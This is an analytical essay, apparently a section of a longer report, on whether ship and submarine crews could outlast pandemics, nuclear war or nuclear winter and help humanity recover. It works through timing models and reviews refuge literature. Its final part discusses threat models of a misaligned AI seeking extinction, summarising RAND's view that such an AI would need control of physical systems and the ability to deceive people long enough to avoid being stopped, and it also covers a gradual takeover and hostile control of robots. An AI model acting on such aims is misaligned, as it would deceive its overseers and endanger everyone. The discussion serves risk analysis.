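A ship at sea would also have to treat its own sick. *U.S. Navy's Response to a Shipboard Coronavirus Outbreak* argues that the Theodore Roosevelt's medical team would soon have run out of capacity without the naval hospital on Guam. COVID-19 killed very few members of these young crews, but if a disease infected 85 per cent of a crew and killed half of those infected, about 43 per cent of those aboard would die, and the ship would have little advantage over a town with the same disease.

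### Tests and quarantine before sailing

A negative test before departure is weak protection, because SARS-CoV-2 may not be detectable for several days after infection. In May 2020, a fishing vessel left Seattle after 120 of the 122 people aboard had taken swab and blood tests, and no swab was positive. It returned sixteen days later with a crew member who needed hospital treatment. Addetia, Crawford and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Neutralizing Antibodies Correlate with Protection from SARS-CoV-2 in Humans* that 104 people had caught the virus. They recovered 39 viral genomes, 38 of which were so alike that they almost certainly came from one outbreak aboard.

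The outbreak on the Argentine trawler Echizen Maru is stranger and less well documented. The Maritime Executive's *Weeks After Heading Out to Sea, Fishing Crew Catches COVID-19* (2020) reports that the 61 crew members tested negative in Buenos Aires in late May, flew to Ushuaia, and quarantined in a hotel for 14 days. Some fell ill weeks after sailing, and 57 tested positive when the ship returned. Alejandra Alfaro, a provincial health official, said the crew had had no contact with dry land for 35 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *At sea for 35 days, sailors mysteriously contract coronavirus*.

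These accounts rely on what officials said in the first days, before they had an explanation. The negative tests came before the flight and the hotel stay, so a crew member could have caught the virus during either. If each infected person passed it on after about five days, seven transmissions in a row would span 35 days, and the early cases could have gone unnoticed if they were mild. Alfaro also said that supplies had come only from Ushuaia. If a boat delivered any of them after the trawler sailed, the virus could also have arrived that way.

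American submarine crews followed a stricter routine, which their commander said had worked. They quarantined for 14 days aboard the submarine at the pier, with tests at the start, after a week and at the end. The whole crew had to test negative before the boat could sail. Because they quarantined together, one person could still infect another near the end, but the repeated tests made detection more likely.

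Vice Admiral Daryl Caudle said in July 2020 that fewer than 0.5 per cent of the submarine force's roughly 24,000 members had caught the virus, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Submarines, usually ideal for disease spread, have kept COVID-19 at bay* (2020). That would be fewer than about 120 people. The article adds that submarine crews had not had an outbreak like the one on the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt.

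Outsiders could do little to check this. Seapower noted in April that nobody had reported a case in the submarine force, but also that the Navy had stopped breaking down its published case counts by part of the fleet. The routine also took time to establish. According to the Arms Control Association, General Mark Milley said on 14 April that the crews of 12 missile submarines were isolating and taking tests before sailing "as tests become available".

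Quarantine also depends on the crew obeying it. In 2020, more than 30 crew members of the British missile submarine HMS Vigilant tested positive for COVID-19 after visiting an American submarine base, according to USNI News' *U.K. Ballistic Missile Sub Crew Suffers COVID-19 Outbreak*. Task & Purpose reports that a US official said they had broken the isolation rules, but that the Royal Navy would not comment. If the crew numbered about 140, at least a fifth had caught the virus.

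A smaller crew is much less likely to bring an infection aboard. Suppose one person in 200 ashore is infected, and each crew member's risk is independent of the others'. The chance that nobody brings the infection aboard is then 0.995<sup>n</sup> for a crew of n. That is 90 per cent for a cargo ship's crew of twenty, 50 per cent for a submarine's crew of 140, and practically zero for the 5,000 people on an aircraft carrier. If screening caught 19 out of every 20 infected people, the chances would rise to 99.5, 97 and 29 per cent.

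### Silent spread

All these precautions depend on somebody knowing there is a disease to look for. Crews who sail during silent spread, the period when a pathogen circulates on land before anyone recognises the danger, have no reason to quarantine and no test to take. Only a crew that left before the pathogen reached its port, and has met nobody since, can be sure it is uninfected.

Some missile-submarine crews were in that position in early 2020. Dominique Salles, a retired French admiral, told the Associated Press that crews who had sailed before the virus spread would probably not hear about the pandemic until they were on their way home (The Independent, *Submariners on top-secret missions still don't know about coronavirus*). He was describing what navies tell their crews, and he gave no test results. We infer from their sailing dates that these crews were free of the virus, and the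 inference is strong for any that left before the end of 2019.

A pathogen can reach a country weeks before the first official case. The Charles de Gaulle left Toulon on 21 January 2020, before France had declared any cases, according to *Research on infectious diseases in the French Armed Forces Health Service*. But doctors near Paris later found the virus in a stored sample from a patient they had treated in late December. The carrier still seems to have left without the virus, since the first known patient aboard fell ill more than five weeks into the voyage. It then lost the protection of isolation by stopping at ports.

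For vessels that do not stop, the share that is safe depends largely on the length of the voyage. If a voyage lasts L days and the pathogen was in the home port for S days before anyone recognised it, the share of vessels at sea that left before it arrived is (L − S)/L. This is the formula used earlier for crews more than two weeks out, with S in place of 14 days.

| Voyage | S = 14 days | S = 30 days | S = 60 days | S = 90 days |
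|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 days | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 days | 65% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 77 days (average Ohio-class patrol) | 82% | 61% | 22% | 0% |
| 200 days (recent British patrols) | 93% | 85% | 70% | 55% |

A merchant ship on a two- or three-week passage therefore has little or no guaranteed protection. Its crew might reach the next port just as an outbreak aboard became obvious, as the Seattle crew did. Submarines on long patrols are much better protected, but they would lose that advantage if they met a supply vessel halfway through, as some British submarines may have done.

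The table is too pessimistic for a disease that starts with a few cases and grows steadily, because most people who sail early, while it is spreading unnoticed, will not have caught it yet. Suppose infections double every five days and reach one person in 200 when the authorities raise the alarm. Thirty days earlier, one person in 12,800 was infected, and a submarine crew of 140 sailing then had about a 99 per cent chance of having no infected members. For a crew sailing fifteen days before the alarm, the chance was still about 92 per cent. A cargo ship that left two weeks before the alarm would probably also be free of infection, provided it had not stopped since.

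A disease that people carry for a long time before falling ill is much more dangerous. HIV spread for years before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. It passes between people far less easily than influenza, but a pathogen that combined a long delay with easy spread could infect much of a port before anyone raised the alarm. Evolution may never produce such a pathogen, but a person or an AI designing one might aim for that combination. Even after two months at sea without illness, the whole crew could be carrying it.

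### Influenza at sea in 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic is a more useful comparison than COVID-19 in one respect, because it killed many healthy young adults. The troopship Tahiti left New Zealand on 10 July 1918 and had few sick people aboard before it reached Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 22 August to join a convoy. Disease was already spreading ashore, so the authorities quarantined the ships in port.

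The quarantine had at least two gaps. The convoy's captains and wireless operators attended a meeting aboard HMS Mantua, which had suffered an influenza outbreak on its way from Britain, and local workers resupplied the Tahiti. Summers, Wilson and colleagues could not tell which brought the virus aboard (*Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918*, 2010). The first patients entered the ship's hospital on 26 August, the day the Tahiti sailed. Three days later, about 800 people were sick. More than 1,000 of the 1,217 aboard fell ill and 77 died, nine of them after reaching England.

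People sleeping in cabins died at about four times the rate of those in hammocks elsewhere. The cabins seem to have had poorer ventilation, especially when the crew closed the portholes at night or to hide the ship from submarines. The disease also incapacitated many of the medical staff when they were needed most.

Ships took the 1918 influenza pandemic to places it had not reached. Historians think HMS Mantua carried its deadly second wave to West Africa. In November 1918, the steamer Talune brought influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. Nearby American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths from it.

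Australia's quarantine kept the second wave out until December, while most other countries acted too late or failed to enforce their rules. In *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships*, Alahakoon, Taylor and McCaw (2023) studied four ships that had influenza aboard on the way to Australia. The Boonah arrived 17 days after leaving Durban with people still sick, and in all 470 of its 1,080 passengers and crew caught the disease. The Devon took 33 days from Suez and had 95 cases among 1,096 people.

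These four ships are not typical, because Alahakoon and colleagues needed large outbreaks with detailed daily records. Of the 79 ships with influenza acquired before or during an overseas voyage, only 22 recorded at least twenty cases on the way. An infection that gets aboard can die out by chance before it spreads far, and the first known case on the Charles de Gaulle infected only one person. A crew planning for survival could not rely on this, because the disease can persist for more than two weeks on a crowded ship, as it did on the Boonah.

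### Coming ashore without immunity

A crew that avoids the disease has no immunity to it when they land. The Seattle outbreak gives a small but direct measure of how much that could matter. Before sailing, three of the 120 people with blood tests had neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from entering cells. None of the three caught the virus aboard, while 103 of the other 117 did. If infection had been a matter of chance, the odds of all three being among the 17 who escaped would have been:

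17/120 × 16/119 × 15/118 = 0.0024, or about 1 in 400

The soldiers on the Tahiti had probably missed the milder first wave too, because there is no evidence that it had reached New Zealand before they sailed. About 69 in every 1,000 died, compared with 15.5 in every 1,000 in New Zealand's worst-hit age group. Lack of immunity may explain part of the gap, but the Tahiti was also carrying nearly twice as many people as it was built for.

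Months apart from other people can also leave a crew vulnerable to ordinary infections. In the 1960s, researchers on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, found that colds broke out among the islanders after ships visited. Even a cold would be a serious problem if many people caught it at once while the group was trying to find food and build shelter.

The danger to a crew coming ashore depends on the pathogen. A virus that lives only in people and leaves the body within weeks disappears from a place once everyone there has died or recovered. Most respiratory viruses survive on surfaces for no more than a few days. But some people carry typhoid for life without symptoms, and plague persists in rodents. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades. Britain tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard Island in Scotland during the Second World War and did not declare the island safe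 until 1990.

The safest course would be to land a few volunteers on an island where nobody had lived and keep them apart from the ship for several times the disease's usual incubation period. If they stayed healthy, the others could follow. Their health would not show whether the next island was safe, or whether any survivors they met there were. A survivor who had recovered might be immune and harmless or might still carry the disease, and the crew could not tell which without laboratory tests.

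## Whether the stores outlast the danger

To survive a pandemic at sea, a crew must have sailed before the pathogen reached its port and must still have enough food to last until it can land safely. A simple timing model gives the share of vessels that would meet both requirements when the alarm came.

### The timing model

Suppose vessels of some type make trips of T days. When people on land recognise the catastrophe, a given vessel has been out for t days, and every value of t from 0 to T is equally likely. Three other numbers matter:

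- E is the vessel's endurance, here the days of food it sailed with.
- S is the length of the silent spread.
- H is the waiting time, from the alarm until it is safe to land somewhere.

The crew sailed before the pathogen reached port if t is at least S. Their remaining food covers the wait if E − t is at least H. A vessel therefore qualifies if t lies between S and E − H, and since t cannot exceed T, the qualifying share is:

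(min(T, E − H) − S) ÷ T, or zero if this is negative

This example assumes 205-day submarine patrols, as in recent British practice, and exactly 205 days of food. If the silent spread lasts 30 days and the wait 90, a boat that has been out for less than 30 days may be carrying the disease, and one that has been out for more than 115 has too little food. The share of boats that qualify is therefore (115 − 30) ÷ 205, or 41 per cent. A nuclear war has no silent spread, so the share rises to 56 per cent. Because Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, these figures are the chance that a single boat qualifies.

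If the crew halve their meals from the day of the alarm, their remaining food lasts twice as long, so a boat can have been out for up to 160 days and still qualify. In the pandemic case, this rationing raises the share of boats that qualify from 41 to 63 per cent.

A submarine with 90 days of food on a 90-day patrol scores zero, because it has enough food for the wait only on the day it sails. If the crew halves its rations, the score rises to 17 per cent. A cargo ship on a 20-day voyage still scores zero when S is 30, however much food it carries.

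The table applies the formula to four kinds of trip, with normal meals throughout. The pandemic columns assume a silent spread of 30 days. The food supplies are assumptions, except for the bulk carrier's 60 days, which come from the earlier example.

| Vessel | Trip, days | Food, days | War, 14-day wait | War, 90-day wait | Pandemic, 30-day wait | Pandemic, 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
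| British missile submarine | 205 | 205 | 93% | 56% | 71% | 41% |
| American missile submarine | 77 | 90 | 99% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Bulk carrier, long passage | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cargo ship, short passage | 20 | 30 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A vessel can qualify only if its endurance (E) is greater than the silent spread (S) plus the wait that follows (H). The crew eat during both periods, so the boats most likely to be uninfected have the least food left. After 200 days at sea, a British crew would almost certainly be free of the disease but have only five days of meals. After 31 days, a crew would have 174 days of meals but would have missed the pathogen by only one day.

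Extra food would largely solve this problem. If the British boat sailed with 90 more days of food than its patrol required, every boat that left before the silent spread would qualify, and the share would be 85 per cent. A grain ship's cargo would also serve as extra food, so a grain ship on a 40-day passage would have a 25 per cent chance of qualifying in both pandemic columns, if its crew could keep the grain dry.

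Crews could also share food. Turchin and Green suggest that submarines might help one another after a catastrophe, but warn that this could spread infection. The boats with food to spare would be those that had left port most recently, so they would also be the most likely to have the disease aboard.

Like the earlier formula for silent spread, the model is too strict about crews that sailed early in the spread. It is too generous in assuming that a stay at sea ends only when the food runs out. H is harder to estimate, since it varies from days to decades depending on the catastrophe and where the crew want to land.

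### Waiting for fallout to decay

Nuclear weapons that explode at or near the ground throw up debris that becomes radioactive fallout. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the most radioactive fallout lands nearby within 24 hours, while smaller particles travel around the world and take longer to fall.

A civil defence rule of thumb is that radiation from fallout drops to about a tenth for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. Suppose a coast near a target receives 10,000 millisieverts an hour one hour after the explosion, enough to give a person in the open a fatal dose within the hour. The rate is then about 100 after two days, 10 after two weeks and 1 after a hundred days. Someone living outdoors there would then still receive 24 millisieverts a day, ten times what people typically receive from natural sources in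 a year.

On a coast with a thousandth of that contamination, the rate after two weeks would be about 0.24 millisieverts a day, which survivors could accept. Many islands in the Southern Hemisphere would probably receive much less, since nearly all the likely targets are in the north. Crews would therefore have to wait days to weeks for fallout to decay in a well-chosen place, and many months near a target. Most vessels at sea have enough food for the shorter wait, but they would also need enough fuel to reach such a place.

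Missile submarines face particular difficulties because they are weapons in the war. Their bases would be among the first targets, so boats in dock and the crews waiting to relieve those at sea would probably be lost. A returning crew might find their port among the most contaminated places on the coast. Launching missiles would reveal a submarine's position to any enemy still able to detect the launch. A submarine ordered to hold its missiles in reserve would stay hidden for weeks after the fighting, while its crew ate food they would need later.

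A slow build-up to war would help in one way, because navies would probably send out every submarine they could. Those boats would have nearly full stores when the war began, and their crews would not have to worry about infection.

### Waiting for harvests to recover

The cold after a nuclear war could last far longer than the dangerous fallout. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities reaches the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, and blocks sunlight for years. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes cooling that begins within weeks, is deepest two to three years after the war and affects both hemispheres. The National Academies expect climate effects to last from weeks to more than a decade. The oceans could stay cool for decades after the smoke has gone.

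Scientists disagree about how severe the effects of a nuclear war would be (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, but also cites modelling by Reisner and colleagues that predicts less soot and milder effects. Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. The National Academies' committee, which did no modelling of its own, found large uncertainties in both.

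In the most severe simulations, with 150 million tonnes of soot, world crop production falls by about 90 per cent three to four years after the war, and the climate stays disrupted for about a decade. Australia and New Zealand do better than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* notes that these simulations leave out crop damage from increased ultraviolet light, so the true losses could be larger.

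No vessel at sea carries ten years of ordinary meals. A nuclear winter makes food hard to grow but does not make the ground dangerous to stand on, so a crew could land as soon as the fallout allowed and live on whatever food they found. Beckstead lists grain stockpiles, livestock, fish, wild animals, and the food in shops and homes. At 0.6 kg of grain each per day, 140 people would need about 310 tonnes for ten years, and a large grain store holds thousands of tonnes.

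Whether the crew could get grain from existing stocks would depend on how many other people had survived. If hundreds of millions had, they would be eating and guarding the same stocks, and humanity's survival would not depend on the crew. If hardly anyone had, a few hundred tonnes of grain would be easy to find, though keeping it dry and free of rats for ten years would take work.

*Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (2020) concludes that fishing could not make up for lost harvests. If people fished as usual, the world catch would fall by up to 29 per cent, according to Rutgers' *Effective pre-war fisheries management could help in global food emergency*. If hungry countries fished harder, the catch would rise by about 30 per cent for a year or two and then drop by up to about 70 per cent.

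These results apply to a world with billions of people to feed. The 70 per cent loss comes partly from overfishing, which would stop if most fishers were dead. A crew of 140 eating half a kilogram of fish each a day would take about 26 tonnes a year, a trivial amount even from badly depleted seas. Their main difficulties would be finding nets and fuel and coping with storms and ice. Turchin and Green point out that a submarine could survive under sea ice in an extreme nuclear winter, but its crew could not fish or land until they found open water.

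### Waiting for a pathogen to disappear

If a virus spreads only between people, the crew can land immediately on an island where nobody has been, but their problem there is finding enough to eat. In a town or port, the wait depends on how long the outbreak lasts.

Ninety days is a plausible wait for one region. If one person in 200 is infected when the alarm comes and the number doubles every five days, the disease reaches nearly everyone in about 40 days. Adding a month for the last patients to die or recover and a three-week margin gives roughly 90 days. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect and reach isolated villages late, so the wait for a whole continent could be much longer.

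A virus that leaves many survivors may never disappear. SARS-CoV-2 is still circulating more than six years after it emerged, because it kills few of those it infects and immunity fades. A pathogen that killed almost everyone would run out of hosts much sooner, so a crew's wait at sea would tend to be shorter in the pandemics where its survival might matter to the species.

This reasoning fails for pathogens that, like plague or anthrax, can persist without people. The worst example in the recent literature is mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the group argued that such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they spread widely in the environment,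 crews might have to wait forever, and they might not be safe at sea either.

A long silent spread would be as bad for crews as a long wait. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios by Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases disrupt food, water, power and policing. In the "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before causing symptoms. The silent spread is short in wildfire, which would probably leave many survivors on land, but long in stealth. With a 90-day wait and normal meals, a silent spread of 115 days is enough to rule out even the British submarine on its 205-day patrol.

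### How a crew would find out

Merchant crews would usually hear about a catastrophe as soon as everyone else, since most ships have satellite communications and radio. A submerged submarine relies on very low frequency radio, which can penetrate several metres of seawater. The crew trail a long wire aerial near the surface and listen to the naval broadcast without transmitting anything that might reveal their position. The signal carries text slowly, so messages are short.

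In a pandemic, the broadcast would probably continue for some time, so the navy could tell the captain what was happening. It might choose not to, since navies already keep bad news from crews on patrol. The crew would then start rationing later. In the British example, the qualifying share is 63 per cent if the crew halve their meals from the day of the alarm, but 56 per cent if they learn of the pandemic and start rationing 30 days late. If they learn 90 days late, rationing no longer helps and the share is back to 41 per cent.

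If the broadcast stopped, the crew would have to work out why. The fault could be in their own receiver or in one transmitter ashore. The United States has several transmitters, and aircraft that can take over if an enemy destroys them, so silence on every channel would be much stronger evidence of a catastrophe. British captains must carry out a series of checks before they conclude that the country no longer has a government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one is to listen for BBC Radio 4.

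A British captain who reached that conclusion would open the letter of last resort. Each new prime minister handwrites the same letter to the captains of all four missile submarines, and it stays locked in a safe aboard. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and placing the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so outsiders do not know what any of them said. Known descriptions of the letters mention only missiles and command, so a crew could not count on finding advice about where to land or how long to wait.

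The letters also assume a nuclear attack, but a captain could not tell from silence alone whether the government had died in a war or a pandemic. For other evidence, the crew could test the air for radioactivity and raise an aerial to search for civilian stations, some of which can be heard across oceans on short wave. If they heard a station in New Zealand broadcasting normally, they would know that others had survived and where to go.

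Turchin and Green expect that a submarine crew would find it hard to tell what kind of catastrophe had happened and how large it was. They propose that the crew send probes to the surface to take samples, use drones, and obtain satellite images before deciding how long to stay submerged and where to land. Today's submarines would have trouble doing much of this. Satellites can stay in orbit for years without help, but people on the ground normally have to point their cameras and process the images. No navy is known to equip a submarine to identify a new virus.

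### Too much damage or too little

A crew with ample food and good information might still die, or might survive along with millions of others. Beckstead argues that most catastrophes would either kill people in refuges too ("overkill") or leave so many survivors elsewhere that nobody needs refuges ("underkill"). A refuge is decisive only if the people inside survive a catastrophe and can then help civilisation recover when those outside could not do so alone.

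Of the catastrophes that other writers have proposed, he considers alien invasion, hostile AI and self-replicating nanomachines too destructive for shelters to help, and earthquakes and hurricanes not destructive enough to threaten humanity's survival. Climate change and nearby supernovae would damage the environment for so long that sheltering from them would achieve little.

Nuclear war fails the test because too many people would survive the attack itself. Beckstead cites a 1979 American government estimate that an all-out war between the superpowers would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians in the first thirty days. Survivors would face the food crisis already described, in which a refuge's supplies would add almost nothing to the world's stocks. In a more recent review, ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

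Only two remaining scenarios might leave the last people alive in a small refuge: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs. Beckstead doubts both. To kill everyone, a pandemic would have to reach more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, who avoid outsiders and already know how to live without modern technology. An attacker might have to spray the pathogen over them from aircraft, or design a disease that animals could carry to them.

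A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing that becomes cobalt-60, whose radioactivity halves only every 5.26 years. Beckstead reports that nobody is publicly known to have built one, and that two analyses found the fallout unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

Under the timing model, crews at sea look even less likely to survive cobalt fallout. After a 205-day patrol, 93 per cent of the cobalt-60 would remain. After five years, Turchin and Green's limit for a submarine without an overhaul, 52 per cent would remain, and the level would take about 17 years to fall to a tenth of the original. A submarine crew could not wait out fallout that covered the whole world. If the fallout missed some islands, a crew could land there, but people already on those islands would have survived too.

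A pandemic is slightly more likely to leave a submarine crew as the only survivors. A disease that only people carry would probably miss some isolated groups on land, and one that lived in wild animals might never go away. For the crew to be the only survivors, the disease would have to reach every inhabited place, perhaps because attackers took it there, and then die out within a few months. This is possible, but few pandemics would meet both conditions.

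Beckstead thinks refuges are more likely to help with recovery than with bare survival. After a very bad pandemic, survivors might be too scattered to organise themselves, while people in a refuge would already be together with food, equipment and useful skills. He also considers whether only people familiar with modern science might ever rebuild an industrial society. A submarine crew fits this role quite well because it is organised and has engineers and a working reactor, though few of its members are likely to know how to farm.

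### Turchin and Green's reply

Turchin and Green accept part of Beckstead's argument, including that refuges wouldn't save anyone from a hostile superintelligent AI. But they think refuges would help against more kinds of disaster than he allows, and that he underestimates pandemics and radiological contamination. In 2017 they expected new technology to make both much more likely within twenty years.

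They argue that hostile people could design a disease to kill everyone, or release many diseases at once. Releasing many would make it less likely that anyone ashore was immune to all of them. The crew would also have to wait longer, because they could not land until the most persistent disease had gone.

Experts disagree widely about the size of this danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible route by which a natural pandemic alone could cause extinction. For engineered pandemics, he cites Snyder-Beattie and Millett, who judge the chance "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate of 1 in 30 this century critics consider too high. If Ord is closer to the truth, Turchin and Green are right that Beckstead dismissed the threat too quickly. But a larger threat does not shorten the wait, so it does not by itself make submarines more useful.

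Their radiological scenarios are cobalt bombs and a nuclear war in which the attackers target nuclear power stations. They mention Status-6, a large Russian nuclear torpedo, as a cobalt-bomb project, though Russia has not confirmed that the weapon would use cobalt. They also argue that the oceans have 400 times the mass of the atmosphere and would dilute radioactive material. The ratio is nearer 270, but they are right that a submarine would be well protected while it stayed in the water. Its crew would have to land eventually, though, and caesium-137, one of the main long-lived contaminants from a wrecked reactor, takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity.

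Turchin and Green concede elsewhere in the paper that refuges would be useless if the biosphere did not return to normal within 10 to 50 years. Their examples include global radioactive contamination and some engineered pandemics, the two dangers over which they criticise Beckstead. Their reply therefore works only for milder versions of these disasters, and existing submarines would help only if the danger passed within months.

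They also value submarines as protection against catastrophes that nobody has thought of, because submarines can move and stay isolated from many kinds of harm. Beckstead expects unknown catastrophes to be like known ones, in that a refuge would be decisive in only a few. Mirror bacteria, which were not on his list in 2015, are a partial test of this. They seem to support his view, because the danger from them might never pass.

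### What the 1 to 10 per cent rests on

Turchin and Green's estimate that a submarine would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity is their own judgement. They support it with no calculation, data or survey of experts, and they admit that such a chance is hard to put into numbers.

The same paper includes a separate calculation about asteroids. Asteroids about 10 km across are roughly thirty times rarer than those of 1 km, and those of 100 km are thirty times rarer again. If submarines could make the difference only for 10 km asteroids, about 97 per cent of impacts would be too small for submarines to be needed, 3 per cent would be cases where they might help, and 0.1 per cent would be too large for them to help. Turchin and Green call this a quick calculation and an imperfect guide to other catastrophes. The 3 per cent is the share of impacts in which submarines might matter,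 not how often they would succeed, so it does not support the range of 1 to 10 per cent, and its falling within that range appears to be a coincidence.

The timing model cannot confirm the estimated 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity, but it can be used to work out what that range implies. In the pandemic example, a British submarine has a 41 per cent chance of being both uninfected and well enough supplied. For its overall chance to fall within the range, the crew would need about a 2 to 24 per cent chance of doing everything else, from finding a safe landing place to raising children there. An American submarine on a 77-day patrol with normal meals has no chance of being both uninfected and well enough supplied, so its overall chance is zero however well the crew might do ashore.

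The 1 to 10 per cent also assumes that the catastrophe has already happened. If the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone on land this century were 1 in 30, the chance that submarines save humanity would be between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300. The 1 in 30 is Ord's estimate for extinction, which should already allow for any crews who survive, so using it here probably understates the benefit slightly. The uncertainty about the pandemic matters far more. If its chance were 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be about 300 times smaller.

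## Whether an AI-directed attack could reach crews at sea

Unlike fallout, a misaligned AI that aimed to kill everyone might search the oceans for the remaining crews, trick them into coming home, or wait for hunger to bring them ashore. The timing model does not account for this, because it assumes that the danger on land passes on its own. Crews hiding from an attacker would have to wait until its machines stopped working or it stopped looking, and either may never happen.

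### The RAND study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The researchers looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether one would try, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A collapse of society did not count as extinction if anyone survived it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that evidence of enormous harm is not evidence of extinction, which requires a separate explanation of why scattered groups could not survive and adapt.

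In the first scenario, nuclear war, Vermeer's team supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, and still expected survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Many people on land would therefore survive, as well as crews at sea.

The second scenario was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report that the AI would need "follow-up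 actions" to reach and kill these groups. The team could neither show that extinction was likely in this scenario nor rule it out.

The third was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and the gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, though it could not identify what an AI would add. A submarine crew could survive the early years of heating in deep water but could not outlast it.

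Disease is therefore the scenario in which crews could matter most. They are already isolated when the attack begins, so they do not have to recognise the danger in time and shut other people out. But if a few thousand people are enough to revive the species, the crews would be essential only if fewer than that survived on land, or about one person in every two or three million. To kill that many people, the attack would have to reach the isolated groups on land, and an attacker able to do that might be able to reach ships as well.

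The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last of these is the most relevant to crews at sea, because an AI would be hunting for them late, when most of the people who run power stations and repair machines were dead.

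The report also considers attacks that combine several methods. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if the AI then used nuclear weapons on the remaining population centres. A small population that survived both would still be at high risk from the next natural disaster, and this would probably apply to a few crews who had just come ashore.

### Overkill and one exception

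Beckstead classes a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as overkill because such a force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Turchin and Green also class it as overkill.

Neither paper explains how the AI would find a submarine or what it would use to sink one. Their argument is that an AI defined as much better than people at everything should also be better at hunting submarines. This is persuasive if the AI already has factories, robots and plenty of time, but less so if it has just wrecked the industrial economy and can use only the satellites, missiles and vessels that still work.

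*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) raises a different objection to the RAND report. It points out that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods the team examined. More importantly, conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. One reader complained that the reply gave no concrete example of a better method. That is true, but the argument about control does not depend on one.

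A takeover of this kind would be worse for crews at sea than a sudden massacre. If governments, ports and navies seemed to be working normally, ships would dock on schedule and submarines would return at the end of their patrols. At recent patrol lengths, every missile-submarine crew now at sea would be ashore within about seven months. Being at sea helps only against an attack that starts suddenly and is obvious enough to make crews stay away from port.

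Turchin and Green describe one AI attack that submarines might survive. In their scenario, a computer virus with some AI capability takes over the world's robots, from self-driving cars to military drones, and turns them against people. The attack ends when the machines run out of energy and nobody is making more of them. Submarines in remote, deep water could outlast it. The two add that most people who work on AI safety consider superintelligence both more likely and more dangerous.

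The crew needs the robots to stop working before its food runs out, so the timing model applies again, with the robots' working life as the waiting time. If the robots lasted 30 days, 85 per cent of British missile submarines on 205-day patrols and 78 per cent of American ones on 77-day patrols would have enough food. If the robots lasted 180 days, the shares would fall to 12 per cent for the British submarines and zero for the American ones.

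A small battery-powered drone typically flies for less than an hour on a charge, but it can recharge for as long as there is electricity. A power grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks, while solar panels could keep some machines going for years. RAND researchers studying robotics warn that there may one day be millions of robots that a software update could put under a hostile AI's control. Researchers on another RAND project imagined an AI that controlled water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. Such an AI could keep its machines charged, and the exception might no longer hold.

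### Finding ships

Most merchant ships repeatedly broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through a transponder, which international rules require larger ships to carry. Satellites can pick up the signal, but a crew can switch the transponder off. Many vessels broadcast nothing, or nothing that appears in public records.

In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with public transponder data. They found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from the transponder data, along with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. Radar works at night and through cloud, which blocks ordinary cameras, but radar satellites do not routinely image the middle of the Pacific. The images in the study covered only about 15 per cent of the ocean,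 mostly coastal waters, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

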